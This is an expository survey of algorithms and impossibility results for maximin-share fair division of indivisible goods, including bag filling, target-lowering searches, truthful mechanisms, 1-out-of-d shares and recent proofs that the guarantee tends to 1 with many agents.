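For a fixed λ, the running time grows in proportion to the number of goods, but the constant factor is enormous. With the constants in the proof by Alon and colleagues, an error of 10% requires λ = 150, and the bound on the number of kinds of bundle then has more than 1,300 digits. Most of those bundles never come up in practice, but Alon and colleagues point out that no scheme can have a running time that is also polynomial in 1/ε unless P = NP.

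### How an existence proof becomes an algorithm

An estimate slightly below an agent's true share weakens her guarantee only slightly. She can divide the goods into n bundles each worth at least her share, and therefore at least the estimate, so the existence proof still works with the estimate in place of the share. She then receives the guaranteed fraction of the estimate, which is almost the same fraction of her share.

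Amanatidis and colleagues used this idea to make the divide-and-match procedure fast. They first compute, for each agent, an estimate that is at most her share and at least 1 − ε′ times it, where ε′ = 3ε/4. The procedure loses another factor of 1 − ε′ because each divider also has to use the scheme to split the goods. Since the procedure's exact factor $\rho_n$ is above 2/3, every agent receives at least

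$$(1-\varepsilon')^2\rho_n \;>\; (1-2\varepsilon')\cdot\frac23 \;=\; \frac23-\varepsilon$$

of her maximin share. The factors 3/4 − ε and 10/13 − ε also come from approximating the shares. Garg and Taki consider such algorithms of little practical use when ε is small.

Overestimates are much easier to compute. An agent's proportional share is never below her maximin share, and computing it takes only addition and one division. The bag-filling algorithm for 2/3 uses only this bound. For higher factors, a target based on the proportional share may be impossible to meet, so the algorithm has to detect this and lower the target without going below the true share.

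### Lowering an upper bound when a test fails

Only one of the four removal rules in Garg and Taki's 3/4 algorithm depends on the agents' shares. This rule gives away $g_1$ and $g_{2n+1}$, and it is safe only if each agent who stays values the pair at no more than a full share. An upper bound on the share is not enough to check this.

The algorithm therefore makes some removals provisionally. It scales each agent's values so that her upper bound is 1, and proceeds as follows:

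1. Apply the three safe rules until none of them applies. These removals are final.
2. Apply all four rules, but only tentatively.
3. Prepare the two-good bags and test whether each remaining agent's upper bound could be her true share.
4. If an agent fails the test, undo the tentative removals, lower her upper bound and return to step 1.
5. If everyone passes, make the tentative removals final and fill the bags.

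The test comes from the existence proof. Suppose an agent values L of the starting bags at less than 3/4, and they fall short of 3/4 by x in total. If her share is 1, the loose goods must be worth at least x + L/8 to her, so if they are worth less, her share is below 1. Only agents with more heavy bags (worth more than 1) than low ones (worth less than 3/4) can fail the test. For any other agent, the loose goods are worth enough because all the goods together are worth n and each heavy bag is worth less than 9/8.

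To find a safe new bound, Garg and Taki compute the levels at which something in the failed run would have changed for her. Four of these levels are 4/3 of her value for a set of goods that a rule might give her, since she would accept that set if her share were at or below that level. The fifth is

$$\frac{\text{value of the low bags and the loose goods}}{7L/8},$$

at which she would pass the test. Her new upper bound is the highest of the five. Her true share can't be higher than this. If it were, she would still refuse all four sets and fail the test after rescaling her values by her true share, but the existence proof shows that no agent with the correct share fails.

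The algorithm makes at most on the order of n³ updates. If one of the first three levels is the highest, the agent can leave immediately with a final bundle. The other two kinds of update can happen to the same agent again only after another agent's update has changed the situation. For m goods in an ordered instance, the algorithm takes on the order of $n^5m$ steps, regardless of the size of the values, and guarantees the full 3/4, with no ε.

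### Rerunning the algorithm with lower targets

Huang and Zhou found a search that relies on far fewer properties of the allocation algorithm it uses. Their algorithm takes any list of targets as input and hands out pairs, triples and filled bags one at a time. An agent whose target is at most her maximin share receives at least 7/9 of that target, whatever the other agents' targets are. So if a run ends with some agents unserved, all of their targets were above their maximin shares.

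The search starts by setting each agent's target to her proportional share. Whenever the algorithm considers a bundle, it checks whether each remaining agent values it at at least 7/9 of her target, and records the bundles she refuses. If the run fails, the algorithm lowers each unserved agent's target to 9/7 of her value for the best bundle she refused, so that she would now just accept it. It then starts again with all the goods.

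For example, suppose three agents all value five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2. Each proportional share is 4 and each maximin share is 3. With a target of 4, a bundle must be worth at least 28/9, or about 3.11. In the first run, one agent leaves with two goods worth 2 each, and another leaves with goods worth 3 and 2. The third agent is left with a single good worth 3, which is not enough. No bundle she refused was worth more than 3, so her target falls to 27/7, or about 3.86. In the second run she accepts a single good worth 3 at the start, and the others receive bundles worth 4 and 5. Everyone now has at least her maximin share, although all three targets are still above 3.

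A target never falls below the agent's true share. Suppose that an unserved agent's new target were below it. Consider another run in which her target is exactly her true share and everyone else's target is the same as in the failed run. Her true share lies between her new target and her old one:

- Every bundle she refused is worth at most 7/9 of the new target, which is less than 7/9 of her share, so she still refuses it.
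- Every bundle she accepted is worth at least 7/9 of the old target, which is more than 7/9 of her share, so she still accepts it.

All the checks have the same results and the algorithm breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it repeats the failed run exactly and leaves her unserved again. But her target now equals her share, so under the guarantee she must be served. This contradiction rules out a new target below her share. The argument changes only one agent's target at a time, so it applies to each unserved agent separately, and the search can lower all their targets at once.

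Every failed run strictly lowers at least one target, and each new target comes from a bundle that the algorithm considered. Huang and Zhou count these bundles to bound the number of runs. Before any bag filling, a bundle contains up to four goods from the top 4n in the ranking, or up to three goods with at least one from the top 4n. During bag filling, a bag consists of three goods in predictable positions and a sequence of consecutive smaller goods. The search therefore needs at most on the order of $n^5m^4$ runs and $n^7m^5$ steps.

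These are worst-case bounds, but they are much higher than Garg and Taki's. For 10 agents and 100 goods, ignoring constant factors, $n^7m^5$ is $10^{17}$, while $n^5m$ is $10^7$. The newer search has the advantage that its safety argument uses only the results of the checks and the guarantee for individual agents. Huang and Zhou believe it could also work with other maximin share algorithms.

### Deciding whether everyone can have a full share

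More than a decade ago, Bouveret and Lemaître asked how hard it is to decide whether an instance has an allocation that gives every agent their full maximin share. Gupta and Seetharaman settled the question for additive valuations in *The Existence of Maximin Share Allocations is $\Delta_2^P$-complete* (September 2026).

Gupta and Seetharaman show that even checking a proposed allocation is co-NP-complete, which means it is as hard as confirming "no" answers to NP problems. A correct "yes" to a problem in NP has a proof that a computer can check quickly. An allocation is not such a proof here, because confirming that an agent has her full share also requires showing that no partition would have guaranteed her more.

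The class $\Delta_2^P$ contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve using the answers to a series of NP questions, where each question can depend on earlier answers. Deciding whether every agent can get her full share is one of these problems. The algorithm finds each agent's share by binary search, using questions about whether the share is at least some number. One more question then determines whether some allocation gives everyone at least her share. Being complete for the class means that the problem is as hard as any other in it.

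A simpler version of the hardness proof, which shows only that the problem is NP-hard, makes the basic idea easier to see. It embeds a partition problem in the grid counterexample for five agents, whose goods can satisfy everyone only if divided by rows or by columns. The numbers in the partition problem add up to 2T, and each becomes an extra good. Two agents ignore these goods and value the grid so that they cannot both accept columns, which forces a division by rows. To the other three agents, every row except the last is short of a full share by T, so at least two of them need extra goods worth T. Everyone can therefore get a full share only if the numbers split into two sets with equal sums. The full proof replaces the partition problem with a more complicated one.

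Gupta and Seetharaman also proved that the question is co-NP-hard for three agents, and for any number of agents with only two different valuations. The answer is always yes when there are two agents or when all agents have the same valuation.

### Asking only which bundle is better

The algorithms so far require agents to put a number on every good. Rankings of the goods are easier to provide, but no algorithm that uses only rankings can guarantee more than $1/H_n$ of the maximin share, where $H_n = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. This bound is about 34% for ten agents and tends to 0 as n grows.

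Asking an agent which of two bundles she prefers reveals more. Earlier algorithms that used only such comparisons guaranteed half of the maximin share. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations*, showed that comparisons are enough to guarantee 1 − ε of it when the number of agents is large enough for the chosen ε. Their algorithm asks at most on the order of

$$\frac{n^2\log m}{\varepsilon}+\frac{n^8}{\varepsilon^6}$$

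questions. The number of goods appears only in a logarithm, and some dependence of this kind is necessary, because any algorithm of this type needs at least on the order of log m comparisons. The power of n is too high for the method to be practical with many people.

### When agents may lie

An agent who knows the others' tastes can sometimes gain by misreporting her own. Suppose a program runs cut and choose, and the cutter values three goods at 5, 3 and 2. If she is honest, the program puts the first good in one bundle and the other two in the second. The chooser mainly wants the third good, so he takes the second bundle and the cutter gets 5. If she instead reports values of 1, 1 and 2, the program puts the third good in a bundle by itself. The chooser takes it, and the cutter gets the other two, which she values at 8.

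A mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by lying. Even with only two agents, no truthful mechanism that gives out all m goods without randomness can guarantee each agent more than 1/⌊m/2⌋ of her maximin share, which is 10% for 20 goods. Recent work therefore allows lotteries. A mechanism is truthful in expectation if honesty maximises each agent's expected value, whatever the others report. Researchers still require every possible outcome of the lottery to give each agent the promised fraction of her share.

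*Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (Ma, Tao and Wang, 2026) gave the first truthful-in-expectation mechanism with a factor that does not shrink as the number of agents grows. Each agent nominates her n − 1 favourite goods. Her probability of receiving a good starts at 1/n, rises by 1/n if she nominated it, and falls by 1/(n(n − 1)) for each other agent who did. With three agents, the only agent to nominate a good receives it with probability 2/3, and the other two each receive it with probability 1/6.

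An agent's report affects only her own bonuses, which are worth most to her if she nominates her true favourites, so she has no reason to lie. The mechanism then uses the reported values to design a lottery with exactly these probabilities, in which no outcome leaves anyone with too little. In each outcome, an agent receives either a good that is valuable enough by itself or a collection of smaller goods as compensation.

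The guarantee is 1/6 of the truncated proportional share, which is an agent's proportional share after capping the value of each good at the truncated share itself. If one of two agents values three goods at 10, 1 and 1, her proportional share is 6, but her truncated share is 2, because (2 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2. The truncated share is never below the maximin share and is quick to compute.

An earlier mechanism by Babaioff, Feige and Manaker Morag guarantees $1/(H_{n-1}+2)$ of the same share using only rankings. That factor tends to 0 as $n$ grows, but it is above 1/6 for up to 31 agents, so the new mechanism gives a better guarantee only when there are more than 31.

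In *On the Limitations of Truthful Maximin Share Approximation*, Babaioff and Frosh (2026) proved upper limits on what any mechanism of this kind can guarantee. For two agents, the best possible factor is exactly 2/3, although cut and choose gives both agents their full shares if they are honest. For three agents, the factor is at most 6/7, and for any larger number it is at most 9/10. The 9/10 limit holds even if all agents rank the goods in the same order and everyone knows this order.

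The instances behind the 9/10 limit have only n + 5 goods, so some allocation always gives every agent her full share, and the whole loss comes from requiring the mechanism to be truthful. As the number of agents grows, the best factor without this requirement tends to 1, while the best factor for truthful mechanisms stays between 1/6 and 9/10. Allowing very small gains from lying does not remove the limit. For example, to guarantee 95% of the maximin share to 100 agents, a mechanism must sometimes leave an honest agent with an expected value at least 0.05% below what she could get by lying.

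## Better guarantees for three or four agents and for few kinds of agent

The factor of 7/9 holds for any number of agents, but larger factors are known for three and four agents. For three agents, Procaccia and Wang's 2014 procedure guaranteed 3/4, and Amanatidis and colleagues raised this to 7/8 in 2015. Gourvès and Monnot reached 8/9 in 2019, according to the survey *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022), and Feige and Norkin reached 11/12 in *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents* (2022). For four agents, the best known factor is 4/5. Feige and Grinberg still listed 11/12 and 4/5 as the best factors in November 2026.

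### Choosing which bundle leaves

The 7/8 algorithm changes the divide-and-match procedure when only the divider can leave. A bundle is acceptable to an agent if it is worth at least 7/8 of her maximin share.

1. If an agent values a single good at 7/8 of her share or more, she takes it, and the other two use cut and choose.
2. Otherwise, agent 1 divides the goods by her MMS partition. If agents 2 and 3 can take different acceptable bundles, they do, and agent 1 gets the third.
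3. If they can't, each of them accepts only one bundle, and it is the same one. Agent 1 must leave with one of the other two. Agent 2 works out how well she could divide the remaining goods in either case, and agent 1 takes the bundle that leaves agent 2 the better division.
4. Agent 2 divides the remaining goods into two bundles, agent 3 chooses one, and agent 2 gets the other.

A small change to the example that limited the 2014 procedure to 3/4 shows why the comparison in step 3 matters.

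| | p | q | r | s | x | y | z | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| E and F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

D divides the goods into ps, qr and xyz. E and F each need a bundle worth at least 3.5, and of these three they accept only qr. D takes ps, because E can then divide the remaining goods into qx and ryz, worth 4 and 5. If D took xyz instead, E could not divide the rest into two bundles worth more than 3 each. With D taking ps, everyone gets her full share.

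To see why one of the two choices always works, let each agent's share be 1. Let A be the bundle that agents 2 and 3 both accept, and let B and C be the bundles they reject. Either choice gives agent 3 enough. She values the removed bundle at less than 7/8, so the rest is worth more than 17/8 to her, and when it is split in two, the better bundle is worth more than 1.

The argument for agent 2 depends on how the goods in C are spread over her own MMS partition. If one of her three bundles loses at most 1/8 when C is removed, it is still worth at least 7/8. What remains of the other two is worth at least 2 − 7/8 = 9/8 in total, so she merges them into one bundle.

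Otherwise, C consists of three pieces worth more than 1/8 each, say $c_1\le c_2\le c_3$. Agent 1 can then leave with B. Agent 2 splits A as evenly as possible into parts worth H and h, with H at least h, and adds the pieces of C in one of three ways:

- H against $h+c_1+c_2+c_3$. This works if H is at least 7/8. If the other side were too small, H would exceed h by more than 3/4, so every good in H would be worth more than 3/4. H would contain at least two of them, because step 1 left no good worth 7/8, and agent 2 could have split A more evenly.
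- $H+c_1+c_2$ against $h+c_3$. This works if the second side is at least 7/8. A is worth more than 10/8, so H is more than 5/8, and the first side is more than 5/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 7/8.
- $H+c_1$ against $h+c_2+c_3$. This works in all other cases. A and C are worth more than 17/8 together, so if one side were below 7/8, the other would be above 10/8. Since H and $h+c_3$ are both below 7/8, either $c_1$ or $c_2$ would be above 3/8. C would then be worth more than 1/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 7/8, but agent 2 rejected it.

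The last two calculations hold only for factors up to 7/8, so this argument cannot prove a better guarantee. When the shares are estimated, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and guarantees 7/8 − ε.

### A full proportional share for one of three agents

Feige and Norkin's allocations satisfy a stronger condition. One agent, chosen in advance, receives her full proportional share, and the other two receive at least 11/12 of their maximin shares. For example, if all three agents value five goods at 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, the chosen agent can receive two goods worth 2 each. This gives her her proportional share of 4 and leaves bundles worth 3 and 5 for the others, whose maximin shares are each 3.

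Feige and Norkin also give examples in which no allocation of this kind achieves a factor above 11/12. Any improvement for three agents must therefore sometimes leave the chosen agent below her proportional share.

For three agents, no guarantee can exceed 39/40 of the maximin share. The instance that proves this uses whole-number values, and each agent's maximin share is 40. The 11/12 guarantee therefore ensures each agent at least 37, while the best allocation gives everyone at least 39.

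### Four agents

Ghodsi and colleagues proved the 4/5 guarantee for four agents as a separate theorem in the paper that established 3/4 for every number of agents. Their reducibility principle limits the proof to instances where no agent can leave by a valid reduction with a target of 4/5. If an agent can leave this way, the maximin shares of the other three do not decrease, and all three can receive 7/8 of their shares.

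In an ordered instance of this kind, every good is worth less than 4/5 of a share to every agent. Goods from the fifth on are worth less than 2/5, and goods from the ninth on less than 4/15. Later bag-filling methods show why 4/5 is a natural limit under these conditions. Suppose that four bags start with two of the top eight goods each. A bag filled with smaller goods is worth less than 4/5 + 4/15 = 16/15 to anyone still waiting, so three of them leave at least

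$$4-3\cdot\frac{16}{15}=\frac45$$

for the last agent. This count fails for an agent who values some starting bag at more than 16/15, and a starting bag can be worth almost 6/5.

Babaioff and Feige also reach 4/5 in *Fair Shares* (2022), using a different method. They define a target value for each agent that a fast algorithm can compute, and some allocation always gives every agent at least their target. For up to four agents, this target is at least 4/5 of the maximin share, so their algorithm guarantees 4/5 in polynomial time, without losing an ε.

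For four agents, the best possible guarantee lies between 4/5 and 20/21, a wider range than for three agents. In the instance by Ezra and Garbuz that gives the upper bound, each agent's maximin share is 21. The 4/5 guarantee gives each agent at least 17, while the best allocation gives everyone at least 20.

### The 1-out-of-5 share

Another way to weaken the standard is to have each agent imagine splitting the goods into more bundles than there are agents. Her 1-out-of-d share is the most she can secure by splitting the goods into d bundles and receiving the worst one. For four agents, the 1-out-of-4 share is the ordinary maximin share, which is sometimes impossible to give to everyone. Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi had shown that 1-out-of-6 shares are always possible. Schwerdtfeger's *1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* (July 2026) settled the remaining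 case by proving that 1-out-of-5 shares are always possible too. Language models helped search for the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked it.

This result guarantees no fixed fraction of the ordinary share. If an agent values four goods at 100 each and a fifth at 1, her maximin share among four agents is 100, but her 1-out-of-5 share is 1. Feige and Grinberg (2026), in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, note that the ratio of the ordinary share to the 1-out-of-5 share has no upper limit. In other instances, the 1-out-of-5 guarantee is stronger than 4/5 of the ordinary share. For example, if an agent values five goods at 1 each, her 1-out-of-5 share and her maximin share are both 1.

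Schwerdtfeger's proof adds a rule to the divide-and-match procedure. The goods are ordered by value, the four most valuable are called anchors, and every bundle that an agent proposes must contain exactly one anchor. Without this rule, a later divider may be unable to make enough acceptable bundles.

After normalisation, each agent can split the goods into five bundles worth exactly 1 each, so the goods are worth 5 to her in total. The first divider needs four bundles, each containing one anchor and worth at least 1 to her. Let m be her value for the least valuable anchor.

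If m is at most 1/3, she fills three bags, each starting with an anchor, until they are worth at least 1. Each exceeds 1 by at most 1/3, so at least 5 − 4 = 1 is left for the fourth. If m is above 1/3, none of her five original bundles contains three anchors, which leaves three cases:

- **Four bundles contain one anchor each.** She adds the fifth bundle to any of them.
- **One bundle contains two anchors.** Two bundles have none. She moves one of the two anchors to an empty-of-anchors bundle and adds the rest of its old bundle to the other.
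- **Two bundles contain two anchors each.** Three bundles have none. She separates the anchors in each pair, which turns a bundle worth 1 into parts worth x and 1 − x. To bring both parts up to 1, she splits an anchor-free bundle into pieces worth about 1 − x and x.

In the last case, indivisible goods may prevent an exact split, but she can always arrange the split so that only one piece is too small, by at most m/2. The same applies to the other pair. She makes up both shortfalls from the third anchor-free bundle, taking goods from it until they cover the first shortfall and using the rest for the second. The goods she takes for the first shortfall exceed it by at most m. The rest is enough for the second because the two shortfalls and this excess add up to at most 2m, which is at most 1 since m is at most 1/2.

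Later dividers have an easier task. Suppose one bundle is gone, and it was worth less than 1 to the next divider. She has three anchors and goods worth more than 4. She fills two bags, and the two goods that complete them are worth at most 1 together, because they and the four anchors are six goods from five original bundles. Two of the six must therefore share a bundle worth 1, and no pair among the six is worth less than the two completing goods. The bags take goods worth at most 3, so more than 1 remains. The task is easier still when two or three bundles are gone.

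### Few kinds of agent

Agents with the same valuation belong to the same type. If all agents but one are of the same type, the version of cut and choose described earlier always produces an allocation that gives every agent a full share. With two agents of each of two types, some instances have no such allocation.

Garg and Shahkar (2025), in *Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types*, proved a guarantee of 4/5 for two types of agent and 16/21 for three, regardless of the number of agents. Agents can be counted as one type if their lists of values are the same when sorted, even if they attach those values to different goods.

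The two-type algorithm first applies the three safe removal rules for one, two and three goods, then normalises and orders the instance. It then takes an MMS partition of the larger type and rearranges it so that every bag contains exactly one of the n most valuable goods.

Suppose one bag has two of these top goods and another has none. The algorithm exchanges the smaller top good for the best good in the second bag, which is worth g to the larger type. This cannot lower the second bag's value. If the first bag falls below 4/5, the top good it gave up was worth more than g + 1/5, and so is the top good it kept. The first bag now contains this remaining top good and a good worth g, so 2g + 1/5 is less than 4/5 and g is less than 3/10. The algorithm can then refill both bags around their top goods. The first ends up worth less than 4/5 + 3/10 = 11/10, which leaves at least 9/10 for the second.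 A similar argument covers bags with more top goods, so every bag is worth at least 4/5 to the larger type.

The larger type now takes the bags that the smaller type values least. If the smaller type accepts all the others, the allocation is complete. If not, it values every bag that left at less than 4/5. The algorithm pools the remaining goods and fills new bags for the smaller type, again with one top good in each. All other goods are worth less than 2/5, so each new bag is worth less than 6/5. At least half of all agents are of the larger type, so the average bag is worth less than

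$$\frac12\left(\frac45+\frac65\right)=1$$

to the smaller type, and the goods cannot run out.

The 4/5 guarantee for two types is still better than the general 7/9, and Ezra and Garbuz's instance shows that it can't exceed 20/21. The guarantee for three types, about 0.762, was better than the general one until later in 2025, when Heidari and colleagues proved 10/13 (about 0.769) for all instances.

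### Why the cases multiply with ten agents

In the 7/8 algorithm, the first divider chooses between two bundles, and only agent 2 has to divide what is left. With ten agents, the first divider may choose among up to nine bundles, and several others may have to divide later. A choice that helps one of them can hurt another, so comparing the options for a single agent is not enough.

Extending Schwerdtfeger's proof to 1-out-of-11 shares for ten agents runs into a similar problem. Nine bags would have to be filled before the last, so the simple argument works only if the least valuable anchor is worth at most 1/9. If it is worth more, one original bundle may contain up to eight anchors, and the ten anchors can be spread over the bundles in 40 patterns instead of three. Schwerdtfeger notes that the repair for two pairs of anchors is not enough when many bundles contain several anchors.

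In Garg and Shahkar's approach, the difficulty grows with the number of types. With two types, agents of the smaller type either accept a bag or reject it. With three, there are four classes of bags, depending on which of the two smaller types accept them, and the hardest case is when many bags are acceptable to neither. Ten types would produce $2^9=512$ classes, each of which could contain more or fewer bags than the number of agents it has to serve.

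## With many agents the guarantee approaches the full share

Proofs are harder for ten agents than for three, but the problem becomes easier again with very many agents. In November 2026, two groups independently proved that for every ε > 0 there is a number $n_\varepsilon$ such that any number of goods can be divided among $n_\varepsilon$ or more agents with each agent getting at least 1 − ε of her maximin share. This means that $\alpha_n$ tends to 1 as n grows.

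Feige and Grinberg had stated this as a conjecture in a paper they posted on 3 November, saying they had no strong belief about whether it was true. They found a proof within days. On 23 November, Biaoshuai Tao told Feige that Lin and colleagues had also proved it, and both groups posted their papers the next day without having seen each other's work. Both groups used OpenAI's models. Feige and Grinberg report that the models helped but, despite many hours of trying, failed to find the proof without the researchers' new ideas.

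### Making more bundles than there are agents

Earlier work instead aimed to give every agent her 1-out-of-d share, for some d larger than n. Budish considered the 1-out-of-(n + 1) share when introducing the maximin share, and could guarantee it by adding some extra goods. Without extra goods, every agent can always get this share when there are at most four agents, but nobody knows whether this is true for five or more.

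A 1-out-of-d guarantee depends only on which bundles an agent prefers, so it is less sensitive to small changes in her values. Akrami, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Approximation Guarantees for Maximin Share*, illustrate this with three agents and four goods, which one agent values at 30, 39, 40 and 41. Her maximin share is 40, so the first good gives her exactly 3/4 of it. If the third good becomes worth 40.1, her maximin share rises to 40.1 and the first good gives her less than 3/4 of it. Her 1-out-of-4 share is 30 in both cases.

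Akrami and colleagues also show that guaranteeing 1-out-of-d shares to n agents is equivalent to guaranteeing full maximin shares to any n agents chosen in advance from a group of d, where the rest may get nothing. They prove that d = 4⌈n/3⌉ is enough, so about three quarters of any group can have their full shares. Their algorithm fills bags that start with two goods each, without valid reductions beforehand, and they give an example where this approach can do no better.

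Ezra and Garbuz were the first to make the number of extra bundles grow more slowly than n, in *Fair Share Allocations for Almost All Agents* (2026). They used the AnyPrice share. Suppose the prices of all the goods add up to 1 and an agent with a budget of 1/d buys the best bundle she can afford. Her AnyPrice share is the value of that bundle under the worst possible prices. It is never below her 1-out-of-d share, because at least one of the d bundles in her best partition costs 1/d or less. Ezra and Garbuz proved that every agent can receive her AnyPrice share if each budget is small enough and the budgets add up to slightly less than 1.

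They also designed a lottery in which each agent's expected value is at least her proportional share. Each agent receives her full maximin share with probability at least $1-O((\log n/n)^{1/3})$, although this does not mean that all agents are likely to receive theirs in the same draw.

Feige and Grinberg then reduced the number of extra bundles to about $46(1+\log_2 n)^2$. The table compares the bounds for a million agents.

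| Bundles that are enough | Extra bundles for a million agents | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2n − 2 | 999,998 | Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi |
| ⌊3n/2⌋ | 500,000 | Hosseini, Searns and Segal-Halevi |
| 4⌈n/3⌉ | 333,336 | Akrami and colleagues |
| n + O(√(n log n)) | about 100,000 | Ezra and Garbuz |
| n + O(log² n) | about 20,000 | Feige and Grinberg |

The last bound has a large constant, so it improves on 4⌈n/3⌉ only when there are more than about 36,000 agents. Neither these bounds nor the 1-out-of-5 result for four agents guarantees a fixed fraction of the ordinary maximin share.

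### Requests with deadlines

The proof of the last bound introduced methods that both groups later used for the main theorem. In an ordered instance, an agent who wants $g_j$ is at least as happy with any good ranked above it. We can therefore treat her bundle as a list of requests, where a request for $g_j$ has deadline $j$ and can be filled by any of $g_1$ to $g_j$. By Hall's theorem, different goods can fill all the requests if and only if, for every $j$, at most $j$ requests have a deadline of $j$ or earlier. In that case, we can fill them all by sorting the requests by deadline and giving $g_1$ to the first, $g_2$ to the second, and so on.

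In the running example, suppose that each agent asks for a bundle from one of her MMS partitions:

- A asks for $g_7$ to $g_{11}$.
- B asks for $g_2$, $g_5$ and $g_6$.
- C asks for $g_1$, $g_4$ and $g_5$.

B and C both want $g_5$, and nobody wants $g_3$. The requests still meet the condition, so C can take $g_3$ and $g_4$ instead of $g_4$ and $g_5$. C then has 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, while A and B each have 9.

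The hard part is choosing one bundle for each agent so that the requests fit. This is easy if agents can choose fractions of bundles. Let each agent put weight 1/d on each bundle in her best partition into d bundles. Together these bundles contain every good once, so her requests with deadlines up to j have total weight j/d. For all n agents, the total is nj/d, which is less than j.

Feige and Grinberg turn the fractions into whole choices with a linear program, which optimises a set of variables subject to linear constraints. A corner solution of such a program has few fractional variables if there are few constraints. One constraint for every rank is too many, so the algorithm enforces them only at selected ranks, called checkpoints, after lowering the fractional weights slightly to make room for any excess between checkpoints. Each round removes a fixed proportion of the fractional weights,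 and at most O(log n) agents lose their bundles. After O(log n) rounds, all but O(log² n) agents have exactly one bundle.

Suppose u agents have no bundle yet, and scale the values so that each agent's 1-out-of-d share is 1. Bag filling can serve all of them if each values the remaining goods at 2u − 1 or more, because each bag given out is worth less than 2 to the agents still without one. Every agent values all the goods at d in total and the goods already given out at no more than n + 1. The remaining goods are therefore worth at least d − n − 1 to each agent, so d − n ≥ 2u is enough.

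A bundle may also contain a huge number of tiny goods, so the proof uses this rounding only for the top nd goods. For goods further down, it calculates the fraction τ of each good that an agent needs and gives her about one good from every 1/τ in the ranking. Rounding up may require one extra good per agent, but there is room for n extra goods that far down the ranking.

### A few spare agents

In the same paper, Feige and Grinberg proved a result close to the main theorem. For any fixed δ > 0 and ε > 0 and large enough n, the algorithm can select n agents from any group of at least (1 + δ)n and give each of them 1 − ε of her maximin share. The shares are the ordinary ones for n agents, so the result avoids the weakness of 1-out-of-d shares, but the algorithm chooses which agents get nothing.

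The known counterexamples for large n still work when there are many more agents than the n that the allocation has to serve. The older grid constructions allow nearly 2n agents, and Ezra and Garbuz's construction allows exponentially many, yet no n of them can all receive their full shares.

The result with spare agents settles the conjecture when there are at most (2 − c)n goods, for a fixed c > 0. Each of the cn most valuable goods is then worth a full share to every agent, by Hummel's argument for small numbers of goods. These goods can therefore satisfy any cn agents. The other goods only have to satisfy (1 − c)n agents, whom the algorithm can choose from all n.

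### Measuring the slack

Lin and colleagues first merge the less valuable goods so that the number of goods is at most a fixed multiple of n. They keep the top goods separate and deal out the rest in turn into packages. Every agent can still split the goods into n bundles worth almost 1 each, and rescaling makes each worth exactly 1.

The proof fixes a number σ slightly below 1 and lists candidate bundles for each agent, all worth at least σ to her:

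- the n bundles in her MMS partition;
- each of these bundles with a few small goods removed, worth at most 1 − σ together;
- for each good, the shortest run of consecutive goods in the ranking that starts there and is worth at least σ.

A linear program then spreads each agent's weight over her candidates. If $x_i(S)$ is the weight that agent i puts on bundle S, the program finds the smallest λ for which

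$$\sum_S x_i(S)=1\ \text{ for every } i,\qquad \sum_i\sum_S x_i(S)\,\bigl|S\cap\{g_1,\dots,g_j\}\bigr|\ \le\ \lambda j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

The second condition limits the demand on every top segment of the ranking. The value λ = 1 is always possible because each agent can put weight 1/n on each bundle in her MMS partition. If λ is smaller, a fraction 1 − λ of every top segment remains free, and the total slack is n(1 − λ).

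Suppose the slack is at least $1536\lceil\log_2 n\rceil^2$. The checkpoint method then gives one candidate each to all but at most $768\lceil\log_2 n\rceil^2$ agents. The free goods are spread over the whole ranking, so every agent's value for them is at least the slack. Bag filling can serve all the remaining agents, because serving each one uses up free goods worth less than 2 to each of the others.

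### What a lack of slack reveals

If the slack is smaller, there are too few free goods for the remaining agents, but the agents' valuations must then have a common structure. Lin and colleagues find this structure using the dual of the linear program, which is a second linear program with the same optimal value. Here, the dual assigns each good a weight, and the weights add up to n and never increase from one good to the next in the ranking.

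Each agent looks for her cheapest candidate bundle. The bundles in her MMS partition cost 1 on average, so her cheapest candidate costs at most 1. The slack equals the sum, over all agents, of the amounts by which these lowest prices fall below 1. So when the slack is small, few agents have a candidate that costs much less than 1.

This is why the list includes the second and third kinds of candidate. A bundle from her MMS partition is still a candidate after some of its small goods are removed, so removing them can't lower its price much, and the goods she considers small must have a very low total price. A run of consecutive goods worth σ is also a candidate, so its price can't be low. Any part of the ranking with a low total price therefore contains few such runs and has little value.

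Together, these facts show that the ranking can be cut at a single point for almost all agents, whom the paper calls ordinary. An ordinary agent values each good above the cut at more than 1 − σ, and all the goods below it combined at only O(log⁴ n), out of a total of n. Almost all agents therefore depend on the same large goods, and each bundle in an ordinary agent's MMS partition contains only a limited number of them.

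The algorithm rounds the values of the large goods down to multiples of a small step, so that each agent's rounded value drops at only a few ranks. It then divides the large goods into a fixed number of intervals, so that no more than about a tenth of the agents have a drop within any one interval. The goods in that interval are interchangeable to all other ordinary agents. The algorithm groups agents whose rounded values match at selected ranks and uses one representative's MMS partition to provide bundles for the whole group.

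These bundles may use the wrong number of goods from some intervals. The algorithm corrects this by replacing a few of the bundles with ones from one reference agent's MMS partition, which go to agents whose values closely match hers. The goods below the cut complete these bundles and also help the agents who are not ordinary. If one of those agents gets too little from the lower goods, she must value the large goods at almost n in total, so her favourite among the spare bundles of large goods is worth almost 1 to her.

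For any fixed ε, the algorithm runs in polynomial time. The same group derived a similar theorem for chores.

### Swapping blocks of bundles

Feige and Grinberg call a good large for an agent if it is worth at least 1/q of her share, where q is a whole number that determines the accuracy. They round the values of large goods down to about q log q levels, so each agent loses at most 1/q of her share. They begin with the case where all goods are large and fall into only a few types, with two goods being of the same type if every agent values them equally.

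Agents with the same valuation form a class. The allocation starts from the MMS partition of one member of the largest class, called the supplier. Every member of her class accepts every bundle in this partition, but other agents may reject most of the bundles. The new technique converts the partition into another agent's MMS partition one small block at a time. In a block-matching, each block of the supplier's bundles corresponds to an equal number of the other agent's bundles that together contain the same number of goods of each type.

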